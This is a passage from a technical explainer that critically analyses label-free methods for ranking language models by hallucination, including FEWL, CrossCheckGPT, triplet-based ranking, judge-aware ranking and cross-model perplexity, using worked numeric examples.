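where g\*(v) = ½tanh(v) and f\*(u) = u. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. Because f\* returns its input, it has no effect here, but other versions of FEWL use a different f\*.

Suppose the target answers, correctly, that the seeds pass through you. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

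| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing happens | The seeds can sprout in your stomach |
| Similarity to closest corrected answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to closest wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expertise gap, r | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Weight, w | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Similarity to target's answer, s | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Similarity on neighbouring questions, p | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward, ½tanh(ws) | 0.269 | 0.050 |
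| Penalty, ½tanh(p) | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.170 | −0.049 |

The average of 0.170 and −0.049 is about 0.061, which is the target's score.

If the target had answered that the seeds will grow inside you, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.9 and the same penalties, its score would have been 0.023. With equal weights, both answers would have scored 0.044, because each closely matches one reference. The true answer scores higher only because the references are weighted by expertise.

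### Why the score is not an error rate

A score of 0.061 doesn't mean the answer has a 6.1% chance of being true or false. With the weights in the table, an answer that matched both references perfectly and resembled none of their answers to neighbouring questions would score only 0.226. An answer that resembles the references' answers to neighbouring questions more than their answers to the question itself can have a negative score.

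The highest possible score also falls as the number of references grows, from 0.381 with one reference to 0.231 with two equally weighted ones and 0.099 with five. The evaluator can therefore lower the scores by adding references or switching to a stricter similarity function, even though the target's answers are no less true.

A FEWL score averaged over many questions still isn't an error rate. The five models that Wei and colleagues ranked had average scores from about −0.003 to 0.040, and the formula doesn't link either figure to a share of false answers. FEWL is designed to rank answers or models. Converting its scores into error rates would require a set of answers already known to be true or false.

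### How much the weights can do

The softmax keeps the weights fairly equal. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, every expertise gap lies between −1 and 1, so one reference can have at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. That ratio requires one reference whose answer is identical to a corrected answer and unlike every wrong one, and another for which the reverse is true. If two references' gaps differ by 0.3, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43.

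The log-odds weights of Ai and colleagues are much less even. On two-option questions, a model with 90% accuracy gets 11 times the weight of a model with 55% accuracy, a model that guesses gets none, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight. FEWL's weights are always positive. In the watermelon example, the second reference gets a third of the total weight even though its answer is closer to a wrong answer than to any corrected one, and agreeing with it still raises the target's score.

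An evaluator could sharpen the weights by dividing the gaps by a small number, called a temperature, before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 0.1, two references whose gaps differ by 0.3 would get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Wei and colleagues use a softmax with a temperature in one check on 100 TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4's weight was above 0.9 on 95 of them, while the weight of Flan-Alpaca, a much weaker model, was close to 0 on 93. The main algorithm has no temperature, so the largest possible weight among three references is 0.79. The results of the check therefore describe a noticeably different method, which is close to using GPT-4 as the only reference.

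In Wei and colleagues' own tests, the share of answer pairs put in the right order was 2 to 3.5 percentage points higher with the main algorithm's weights than with equal weights.

The weights are also only relative. A single reference always has a weight of 1, however closely its answer matches the intentionally wrong ones, and the weights of three references with no expertise sum to 1, just as those of three expert references would. Wei and colleagues accept that at least one reference must have some expertise on the question, and that the problem may be unsolvable otherwise.

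### The penalty for generic answers

Wei and colleagues call the penalty a "laziness penalty" and explain it with an example about colours. A reference model is asked for the primary colours in the RYB colour model, which painters use, and answers "Red, Green, and Blue" instead of red, yellow and blue. It gives the same answer, this time correctly, when asked about the RGB colour model used in digital screens. Because the reference model gives the same answer to two similar questions with different right answers, it is probably unreliable on the topic, and Wei and colleagues argue that it should lose credit.

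In this explanation, the penalty compares two answers from the same reference. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes the penalty as a check on the reference's consistency across similar questions. But the formula compares the *target's* answer with the reference's answer to the neighbouring question.

The penalty in the formula can change how the candidate answers to a question rank. If it depended only on the reference's answers, it would lower every candidate's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

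For example, the colour question can be scored with one reference, one neighbouring question, and ROUGE-L as the similarity function. ROUGE-L gives "Red, Yellow, and Blue" and "Red, Green, and Blue" a similarity of 0.75.

| Reference's answers (RYB question, RGB question) | Score if target answers "Red, Yellow, and Blue" | Score if target answers "Red, Green, and Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | 0.063 | −0.063 |
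| "Red, Green, and Blue" both times | 0 | 0 |

When the reference model answers both questions correctly, the penalty gives the wrong answer a negative score, because that answer is correct for the other question. When a lazy reference gives the same reply to both questions, the reward and the penalty cancel out whatever the target model answers, so the reference has no influence on the score. This is arguably a better result than the verbal explanation describes.

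Wei and colleagues give an example in which the penalty changes which answer scores higher. The question asks for the most common use of opt-in e-mail marketing. The right answer is a newsletter to a firm's customers, and the wrong one is about viral messages for people with large social networks. The wrong answer scored higher without the penalty, by 0.602 to 0.398, but the right answer scored higher with it, by 0.522 to 0.478. The wrong answer presumably resembled the reference model's answers to other marketing questions.

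The penalty can also lower the scores of correct answers, because neighbouring questions sometimes share an answer. For example, "Jane Austen" answers both "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" If a single reference answers both questions correctly, the target scores 0 whether it says "Jane Austen" or "Charlotte Brontë", because each name is equally similar to both reference answers.

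To see how common this is, Wei and colleagues paired each of 100 TruthfulQA questions with the gold answers to its ten nearest neighbours. GPT-4 judged these borrowed answers to be usually wrong for the original question. They also exclude neighbours that are too similar to the question. These measures seem adequate for TruthfulQA, but a dataset with hundreds of questions about the same few authors or countries would be riskier.

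### The penalty as a correction for chance agreement

In their theoretical analysis, Wei and colleagues replace the neighbouring questions with random ones. The penalty then measures *chance agreement*, which is how often two models would agree if one model's answer were compared with the other's answer to a different question.

For example, suppose a reference answers yes to 80% of a set of yes/no questions and a target answers yes to all of them. They agree on 80% of the questions. Pairing the target's answer to one question with the reference's answer to another also gives 80% agreement, so the difference is zero. The target gets no credit after the correction because its answers contain no information about the questions.

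Two models that are 90% and 80% accurate and err independently agree on 74% of questions split evenly between yes and no, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference, 0.24, is half the value of b for the same two models in the earlier three-model example (0.48). So b already corrects for chance agreement on questions with fixed options, and FEWL's penalty extends that correction to free-form answers.

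Wei and colleagues tried both random and neighbouring questions for the penalty, and the random ones worked at least as well. The penalty may therefore help mostly by removing chance agreement, rather than by detecting reference models that give generic answers on a particular topic.

The theory behind FEWL's formula uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, one distribution describes pairs of answers that the target and the reference give to the same question, and the other describes pairs of answers to unrelated questions. If the target's answers carry no information about the reference's, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) call this divergence *f-mutual information* in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* and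 use it to decide how much to pay people for answers that nobody can check.

FEWL's main version uses an f-divergence called total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example with 90% and 80% accuracy, the two models both answer yes on 37% of the questions, both answer no on 37%, and disagree in each direction on 13%. Answers paired at random would fall into each of the four groups 25% of the time. The actual and random probabilities differ by 0.12 in each group, so the total variation is 0.24, the same as the agreement minus the chance agreement.

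Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible pairs of free-form answers, so the total variation can't be computed directly, but it can be bounded from below. For any function g that assigns each pair of answers a number between −½ and ½, the average of g over same-question pairs minus its average over unrelated pairs is at most the total variation. The two are equal when g is ½ for every pair that is more common among same-question pairs than among unrelated pairs, and −½ for every pair that is less common.

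*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a paper on training neural networks to generate images and other data, uses ½tanh(v) as the last step of a network that learns g from examples. Training raises the lower bound towards the true divergence. FEWL doesn't train g but applies ½tanh(v) to a ready-made similarity between 0 and 1, so the output can only be between 0 and 0.381. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the two models in the example get 0.381 × 0.24, or about 0.09, although the total variation is 0.24.

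### Weights on the reward alone

The published algorithm and the theory also apply the weights differently. In the theory, a reference's weight multiplies the whole difference between reward and penalty, and the evaluator adds up the results. In the algorithm, the weight multiplies only the similarity inside the reward, and the evaluator divides by the number of references even though the weights already add up to 1. Adding references therefore shrinks the rewards but not the penalties.

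With five equally weighted references, this can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answer A has a similarity of 1 to all five references and 0.2 to their answers on neighbouring questions, while answer B has similarities of 0.5 and 0.05.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm | 0 | 0.025 |
| Weights as in the theory | 0.282 | 0.206 |

Under the published algorithm, an answer that fully agrees with five references gets the same score as one that resembles nothing it is compared with. The difference between the algorithm and the theory is smaller in the watermelon example, which has only two references. There the true answer scores 0.061 with the algorithm's weights and 0.189 with the theory's. An evaluator who wants to use many references would be safer with the theoretical version.

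### What Theorem 3.4 guarantees

Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, FEWL gives the best model the highest score even though it never uses a gold answer. The "best model" here is the one that would have the highest expected FEWL score if gold answers took the place of the references' answers. Theorem 3.4 states that, with the reference models' answers, the expected score of this best model is still at least as high as that of any other model. The proof relies on three assumptions:

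- *Constant expertise.* Each reference has the same weight on every question.
- *Common data distribution.* The target, the references and the best model all draw their answers from the same set of possible answers.
- *Conditional independence.* Given the best model's answer, a reference's answer carries no further information about the target's answer.

FEWL differs from a fixed weighting because it computes new weights for every question, and assuming constant expertise removes that difference. Wei and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a model's expertise may vary little within one field, such as linear algebra. They also cite the check in which GPT-4 had nearly all the weight on almost every question.

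The proof has four steps:

1. The target's expected score with a given reference is at most the f-mutual information between their answers, because the score is a lower bound on it.
2. That f-mutual information is at most the f-mutual information between the best model's answers and the reference's.
3. The best model's expected score equals its f-mutual information with the reference.
4. Multiplying by each reference's weight and adding up the results preserves the inequality.

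The comparison between the target and the best model uses the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, altering data without consulting any other source can't increase the information the data carries about something else. Suppose the best model is always right on balanced yes/no questions and the reference is right on 70%. They agree on 70% of the questions, 20 percentage points above chance. A target that repeats the best model's answers but flips a random 10% of them agrees with the reference on 66%, or 16 points above chance.

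The weak point is the claim that the best model's score *equals* its f-mutual information with the reference. That is true if g is the function that maximises the lower bound, but FEWL uses a fixed similarity function. For example, a reference that gets every yes/no question wrong satisfies all three assumptions, because the right answer fully determines the reference's answer. A perfect model never agrees with this reference and scores −0.19, while a model that is always wrong scores +0.19. With a trained g, disagreement would have raised the score.

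But training g would create a different problem. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a payment rule with no prior information about how answers are distributed can't pay people strictly more for honest answers than for consistently relabelled ones, such as answers with "good" and "bad" swapped. With a trained g, a target that swapped yes and no throughout would therefore get the same score as a perfect model. FEWL's fixed similarity avoids this because "yes" always matches "yes", but it requires the extra assumption that the references are better than chance.

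With that assumption, an earlier result by two of FEWL's authors supports the method better than Theorem 3.4 does, at least for yes/no questions. Wei and Liu (2020) studied classifiers that learn from partly wrong labels in *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*. Let e₊ be the share of questions with the true answer yes that the reference gets wrong, and e₋ the share with the true answer no that it gets wrong. If the reference's mistakes depend only on the true answer, then for total variation and *any* fixed g,

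score against the reference = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × score against gold answers

A reference with error rates of 10% and 20% multiplies every target's score by 0.7, so the full ranking of the targets stays the same. A reference that is always wrong multiplies the scores by −1, which reverses the ranking.

Theorem 3.4 covers only the top position. Even with gold answers as the reference, a score corrected for chance agreement can put the other models in a different order from their error rates. Suppose 90% of the claims in a test are true. With a match counted as 1 and a mismatch as 0, three models would compare as follows:

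| Target model | Error rate | Agreement with gold answers | Chance agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 82% | 18 points |
| Right on 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones | 20% | 80% | 69.2% | 10.8 points |
| Answers "true" to everything | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The perfect model comes first, as the theorem requires. The model that answers "true" to everything comes last, even though it makes half as many errors as the model above it. That order makes sense for finding models that can tell true claims from false ones, but it is wrong for ranking models by factual error rate.

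### A model that copies its reference

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Wei and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a reference that answers "Nothing happens" and a best model that answers "Nothing happens if you eat watermelon seeds". A target might reword or garble the best model's answer. The example covers differences in wording and independent mistakes, but not a false belief that the target and the reference share.

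A reference model might be right on 70% of balanced yes/no questions and err equally often in both directions. One target model might copy the reference's answer every time, while another is always right.

| Target model | Error rate | Agreement with the reference | Agreement above chance | FEWL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference | 30% | 100% | 50 points | 0.190 |
| Always right | 0% | 70% | 20 points | 0.076 |

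The copy scores far higher than the perfect model. The penalty doesn't change their order, because the copy's answers vary from question to question just as the right answers do, and chance agreement is 50% for both targets. A trained g wouldn't help either, since no model's answers can carry more information about the reference's answers than an exact copy does. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply, because the copy gets its answers directly from the reference, not from the best model.

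Partial copying has the same effect on a smaller scale. A target that copies the reference on a random 10% of the questions and answers the rest correctly has an error rate of 3% and agrees with the reference on 73% of the questions. Each percentage point of error added by copying also raises agreement with the reference by one point, which improves the target's score.

Adding enough unrelated references can fix this. Suppose each new reference is also right on 70% of the questions, with independent errors. The copy agrees with each of them on 58% of the questions, and the perfect model agrees with each on 70%. With three equally weighted references in total, the copy still scores higher, averaging 72% agreement to the perfect model's 70%. With four, the copy's average drops to 68.5%, below the perfect model's.

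If the weights are applied as in the theory, the copy regains the lead once the reference it copies has more than 28.6% of the total weight. An expertise gap only 0.19 larger than those of the other three references would give that reference enough weight.

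## Ranking models by whether other models' answers support theirs

FEWL compares whole answers, which suits short replies better than long biographies. Two accurate biographies of the same person may share few sentences, and one false date hardly changes how similar they are. *CrossCheckGPT* (Sun et al., 2024) therefore scores an answer one sentence at a time. It adapts SelfCheckGPT, which samples more passages from the target model and asks a judge whether they support each sentence. CrossCheckGPT takes those passages from other models instead, on the reasoning that independent models often repeat the same fact but rarely invent the same falsehood.

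Every target model responds to the same requests, and the one whose sentences have the most support from other models' answers ranks as the least prone to hallucination.

### Explicit and implicit checks

In the explicit version, each reference model writes several passages in response to the request that the target answered. A judge compares a sentence with one passage at a time and decides whether the passage supports it. If reference j wrote Nⱼ passages and uⱼ of them fail to support the sentence, the sentence's score is

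score = Σⱼ ηⱼuⱼ / Σⱼ ηⱼNⱼ

where ηⱼ is the weight of reference j. A score of 0 means that every passage supports the sentence, and 1 means that none does. The target's score is the average over its sentences and then over all requests.

In the implicit version, each reference model receives the target's sentence, with a warning that it might be inaccurate, and lists possible errors instead of writing a passage. The judge uses each list to give a verdict yⱼ, which is 1 if the sentence seems wrong and 0 if not. The sentence's score is Σⱼ ηⱼyⱼ.

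The references can have equal weights, or weights that depend on how consistent they are:

ηⱼ = exp(−Sⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(−Sₖ/T)

Here Sⱼ is reference j's own SelfCheckGPT score, which is high when its passages contradict or fail to support each other. The temperature T controls how uneven the weights are. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.1 for biographies, so a reference whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The weights stay the same for the whole test, unlike FEWL's, because separate weights for each passage added noise. A more consistent reference gets more weight, whether or not it is right.

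Suppose reference A has a SelfCheckGPT score of 0.3 and reference B has a score of 0.5, which gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The target writes three sentences about Jane Austen, and each reference writes 20 passages about her. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Target's sentence | True? | A's passages without support | B's passages without support | Score, equal weights | Score, consistency weights |
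|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austen wrote *Emma* | Yes | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| She accepted a marriage proposal in 1802 and withdrew the next day | Yes | 17 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| She married in 1802 | No | 20 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

With equal weights, the true sentence about the proposal scores worse than the false one about the marriage. The consistency weights rank them correctly, but only because A sometimes mentions the proposal. The target's overall score with these weights is 0.65, although only one of its three sentences is false. The judge decides whether a passage supports a sentence, so omitting a fact counts the same as contradicting it.

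Even careful people leave out facts that others include. For a test on videos, Sun and colleagues asked annotators to write descriptions free of hallucinations, and more than one person described 39 of the videos. GPT-4 split these descriptions into single facts and looked for each fact in another annotator's description. It found support for 65% of the facts about the sound and 62% of those about the picture. About 10% contradicted the other description, and the rest were neither supported nor contradicted. Counting every unsupported fact as an error would give these descriptions an error rate of more than a third. A target model could also improve its rank by leaving out unusual details, whether or not they were true.

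### Biographies, and a target stronger than its references

The main text test used the 238 subjects from the SelfCheckGPT study. Ten small open models wrote biographies of them, and Mistral-7B was the judge. Eight of the ten also served as references, with 20 passages each. Four of the references were based on Llama 2 and four on Mistral, open model families that are now several generations old.

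Sun and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with a leaderboard that averages each model's rank on ten hallucination benchmarks. The explicit version had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the leaderboard when it used consistency weights and 0.77 when it used equal weights. The correlation was 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.57 for the implicit version.

The 0.82 correlation is somewhat inflated because Sun and colleagues chose T = 0.1 to maximize the correlation with this same leaderboard, which an evaluator without an answer key couldn't do. It is also very uncertain, since with ten models an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.96. CrossCheckGPT's advantage over SelfCheckGPT doesn't seem to depend on which people the biographies were about, though, since it did better on 90% of separate subsets of the documents.

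The leaderboard covers trivia, summaries and dialogue rather than biographies, and its components often rank models differently. The models' ranks on TriviaQA and on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, had a correlation of −0.72. A more direct comparison replaced the references' passages with Wikipedia text. Across individual biographies, scores from the explicit version with equal weights had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the Wikipedia-based scores, compared with 0.74 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.18 for the implicit version.

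Sun and colleagues then added GPT-4 as an eleventh target, without making it a reference. It was much stronger than any of the eight references, which presumably lacked many of the facts it got right. The correlation with the scores based on Wikipedia fell from 0.82 to 0.77 with equal weights but stayed at 0.82 with consistency weights. GPT-4 wrote only one in eleven of the biographies, so its scores may have suffered more than the overall drop suggests. Weighting can give better-informed references more influence, but it can't supply facts that all the references lack.

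On two question-answering benchmarks, CrossCheckGPT ranked eight models well but was much less accurate about single answers. On HaluEval QA, its rank correlation for models was 0.88, compared with 0.31 for SelfCheckGPT, but its correlation for single answers was 0.22. On TruthfulQA, both methods had a rank correlation of 0.76 for models, and CrossCheckGPT's correlation for single answers was 0.34.

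### Why neither version always wins

For images, the implicit version ranked the models more accurately than the explicit version, the reverse of the earlier result. Nine models described pictures from the MHaluBench dataset, and all nine also served as references. People labelled the facts in 30 descriptions from each model as true or hallucinated, 3,237 facts in all. The implicit version's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from these labels, with only one pair of neighbouring models swapped. The explicit version's correlation was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.73 with consistency weights.

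The table compares the versions with consistency weights on all four tasks.

| Task | Source of the true ranking | SelfCheckGPT | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Leaderboard of ten benchmarks | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Image descriptions | Human labels | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Descriptions of a video's picture | Comparison with human-written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
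| Descriptions of a video's sound | Comparison with human-written descriptions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The 0.98 depends a lot on which ranking is used for comparison. Against a ranking from two existing image benchmarks, CHAIR and POPE, the implicit version scored only 0.50 and the explicit version 0.47. The human labels are the more direct test because they cover the same descriptions that the models wrote. For video, the explicit version's lead over SelfCheckGPT on the picture is so small that swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking could explain it.

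Sun and colleagues suggest that passages work better when a request has many acceptable answers, because varied passages cover more of what a true answer might contain. Direct checking may help a reference focus on one detail of the input. Another likely reason is that a model checking an image description has the image to check against, while a model checking a biography has only its memory. But the references also had the video and audio in the video tests, and the implicit version did badly there.

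Their practical rule is to use the explicit version when the models' SelfCheckGPT scores are high and the implicit version when they are low. The average score was 17% for images and between 40% and 42% for the other three tasks. The rule fits all four tasks, but they derived it from those same tasks, and only one had a low average.

### Favouring relatives

A reference's passages are more likely to support a target's sentences if the two models come from the same family. Sun and colleagues measured this by splitting the references for the biographies into their two families. Vicuna, one of the targets, is Llama 2 with further training.

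| References | Vicuna's score | Mistral's score | Rank correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four based on Llama 2 | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.55 |
| Four based on Mistral | 45.0% | 41.8% | 0.82 |
| All eight | 44.8% | 44.9% | 0.82 |

Lower scores are better, so Vicuna beats Mistral by 2.7 points when the references are based on Llama 2, and Mistral beats Vicuna by 3.2 when they are based on Mistral. With all eight references, the gap between the two models is 0.1 points. The overall ranking from the mixture was hardly better than the one from the Mistral group alone, but an evaluator without an answer key couldn't have known that the Mistral group was better than the Llama 2 group.

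Using references from two model families evens out the advantage between those families but doesn't help a target from a third. Falcon-7B, another of the ten targets, had neither relatives nor its own passages among the references, while eight of the other targets were partly checked against their own passages. Since references favour related models, an evaluator would do better to exclude each target from its own pool of references, especially in the implicit version, where the target would be checking its own sentences for errors. The weights don't correct for any of this, because they ignore how similar the references are. Five near-copies of one model would count almost as five independent references, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

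CrossCheckGPT does remove one way of manipulating the ranking. A developer can make a model's answers more uniform by lowering its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. In a test on image descriptions, raising a target model's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased its SelfCheckGPT score by as much as 35%, enough to change the ranking considerably. CrossCheckGPT's rankings were more stable because most of the passages used to check a target come from other models.

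### Finding the worst of three

CrossCheckGPT needs a separate judge and a set of references that the evaluator trusts at least a little. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) tried to do without either in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They took three models at a time and had each one evaluate the other two. An expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person should both recognise a novice, so the model that both others rate lower is probably the worst of the three.

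Each of the three models serves in turn as the reference for the other two. The evaluator compares their answers with the reference model's answer and prefers the closer one, so the reference model doesn't need to read them.

Dhurandhar and colleagues give a condition under which this always finds the worst model. Let the accuracies be a₁ > a₂ > a₃, and suppose at first that no two models ever give the same wrong answer. The two better models are both right on at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions, even if their errors overlap as little as possible. The worst model can agree with either of them on at most a₃. If two models can share wrong answers on up to a fraction c of the questions, the worst model's agreement can rise to a₃ + c. Both of the better models therefore vote against it if

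a₃ + c < a₁ + a₂ − 1

For models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the condition holds as long as they share wrong answers on fewer than 10% of the questions. It limits how often models make the same mistake but doesn't require their errors to be independent. It is also stricter than necessary. In the paper's example, models with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% just miss the condition, but the method still finds the worst one.

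This ranking method can fail badly when some of the models are related. Suppose model A is right on 90% of the questions, B on 70% and C on 60%. B and C belong to one family and give the same wrong answers on 30% of the questions. A's errors fall on some of those questions too, but its wrong answers differ from theirs.

| Pair | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 0% | 70% |
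| A and C | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| B and C | 60% | 30% | 90% |

B prefers C to A, and C prefers B to A. The best of the three gets two votes as the worst.

### From triplets to a full ranking

The greedy procedure starts with three models, removes the one voted worst, adds the next model on the list and repeats until it reaches the end of the list. The two models left should be the best two. The procedure then runs again on the removed models to find the next two, and so on. One of the first two models, picked at random, takes first place, so the top two are in the wrong order half the time even if the condition above holds for every triplet. The model in first place is then used to order each later pair.

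The full procedure compares every possible triplet and gives each model a reputation, which starts at 1:

1. For every pair of models, add up the votes of all the other models, each multiplied by the voter's reputation.
2. Set each model's new reputation to the share of the other models that it beats or ties with.
3. Repeat until the reputations stop changing.

With 15 models, the full procedure uses 455 triplets, compared with 49 for the greedy procedure's search. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove nothing about when the full procedure gives the right order. In the example with A, B and C, the reputations after one round are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A's vote then has no weight, so B and C tie, and the procedure settles with B and C at 1 and A, the best model, at 0.

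In the largest test, 40 models summarized news articles, and Dhurandhar and colleagues drew samples of 5 to 15 models from these. They measured how close two summaries were by counting the pairs of consecutive words they shared (ROUGE-2). The baseline built a reference from the most common short fragments in all the models' summaries. The table shows results with 3,000 summaries per model.

| Dataset | Measure | Most common answer | Greedy | Full |
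|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rank-biased overlap | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Precision in the top five | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| XSum | Rank-biased overlap | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| XSum | Precision in the top five | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Rank-biased overlap compares two orderings, giving more weight to the top places, and a perfect match scores 1. In the usual extrapolated form, with the setting that Dhurandhar and colleagues report, a random order of ten models would average about 0.80, so even a high score can be weak evidence of a good ranking. The improvement in the top five is better evidence that the triplets work. In a smaller comparison on ten models, the greedy procedure scored 0.84 and Prometheus-2, a model trained as a judge, scored 0.81, so neither was clearly better than chance on this measure.

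The "true" ranking in the summary test also came from ROUGE-2, which compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. A model whose wording resembled both the other models' and the human writers' would rank high in both rankings whether or not its summaries were factually correct, so the test provides little evidence about factual errors.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also simulated multiple-choice answers from models with known accuracies. With only two options, both procedures failed, and so did choosing the most common answer. They attribute this to weak models raising each other's rankings, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. In one of these two-option simulations, the best of 25 models was right only 50% of the time, so no model beat guessing. This is the mirror problem from the three-model calculation, where using references that are worse than chance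 ranks the less accurate of two models higher. With many options, wrong answers rarely match, and the most common answer was a very good reference. However, the triplet procedures worked better when the evaluator sometimes misjudged whether two answers matched.

In a final, very small test, the full procedure ranked four versions of a chatbot on 100 prompts about moral questions. It agreed with three human annotators on the best and worst versions but ranked the middle two in the opposite order.

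### Estimating how well each judge discriminates

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, criticise both triplet procedures. The greedy one treats all judges as equally reliable, and the full one's reputations have no statistical meaning, so neither can show whether a difference in rank is larger than chance. Their alternative gives each model i a quality score sᵢ and each judge k a discrimination γₖ, and estimates both from the judges' preferences:

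P(judge k prefers model 1 to model 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(s₁ − s₂)))

Xu and colleagues estimated γ for a pool of eight judges and got values from 0.046 to 3.51. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the judge with the highest γ prefers the better model 85% of the time, while the judge with the lowest does so 51% of the time, so its votes hardly matter. Reversing the signs of all the scores and all the γs would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the method has to assume that γ is positive.

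Ten judge models ranked 20 older chatbots on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. With weighted judges, the ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the one from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all the judges had equal weight. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and second-place Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals of about 0.2 on either side, so the data don't show which is better. Human votes also reflect general preference, so a false answer can win votes if it is well written.

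Xu and colleagues compare their method with equal weights but not with the triplet procedures. Their simulations show that equal weights can make a ranking more confidently wrong as data accumulate, because the intervals shrink around a biased estimate. Correlated errors could have the same effect on their own method, which assumes that the judges err independently once the scores and γs are known. They describe γ as agreement with the ranking the method has learned, not as correctness. In the example with A, B and C, the three votes fit the order B, C, A without contradiction, so this method would also put the best model last.

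## Scoring an answer by the probabilities other models assign

All the comparisons so far use text that a reference model writes. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. An evaluator with access to these probabilities, which usually requires an open model, can measure the probability that a reference model assigns to the target's answer, without having the reference model write anything.

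### Surprise and uncertainty

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose two scores of this kind. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the target's answer once. *Cross-model perplexity* measures the verifier's surprise at the answer:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and p is the verifier's probability. The lowest possible value is 1, and a higher value makes the answer more suspect. *Cross-model entropy* measures how uncertain the verifier is about each token, whichever token the target chose:

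CME = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ p log p over every token that could come at position t

Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the target answers 1942 instead of 1941. The verifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to 1941 and 0.05 each to 1942 and 1939. If a year is a single token, the perplexity is 1/0.05 = 20 for the wrong answer and 1.1 for the right one. The entropy is 0.39 for both, because it depends only on the text before the token. For one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, cross-model entropy can help identify a hard question, but it is the same whichever answer the target gives.

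Perplexity has the opposite weakness in long answers, where one false token has little effect on the average. If the wrong year appears in a ten-token answer and the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.5.

Gorbett and Jana tested both scores on seven small open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the target. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 across 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the target's own entropy. The next table covers only the pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate, because the more compute-intensive methods in the last two columns have results only for those pairs.

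| Test | Target's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Verifier gives a different answer | Semantic entropy, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 | 0.728 |

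Cross-model scores have the largest advantage when the target is confidently wrong and the verifier would answer correctly. On MMLU, OLMo-7B's own entropy was useless for finding its errors (0.503), but Qwen-7B's perplexity found them well (0.896). If both models make the same mistake, the verifier assigns the wrong answer a high probability and the error goes undetected.

Having the verifier answer the question and checking whether its answer differs from the target's was at least as good on all four tests. On MMLU, this takes almost no extra computation, since the pass that gives the probabilities also shows which letter the verifier would choose. On GSM8K, the verifier has to work through each problem, which takes far more computation but raises the AUROC from about 0.62 to 0.90. Restricting perplexity to the final number didn't help in a related test of when to pass a question to the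 stronger model, probably because the verifier has already processed the target's faulty working, which makes the wrong result look likely.

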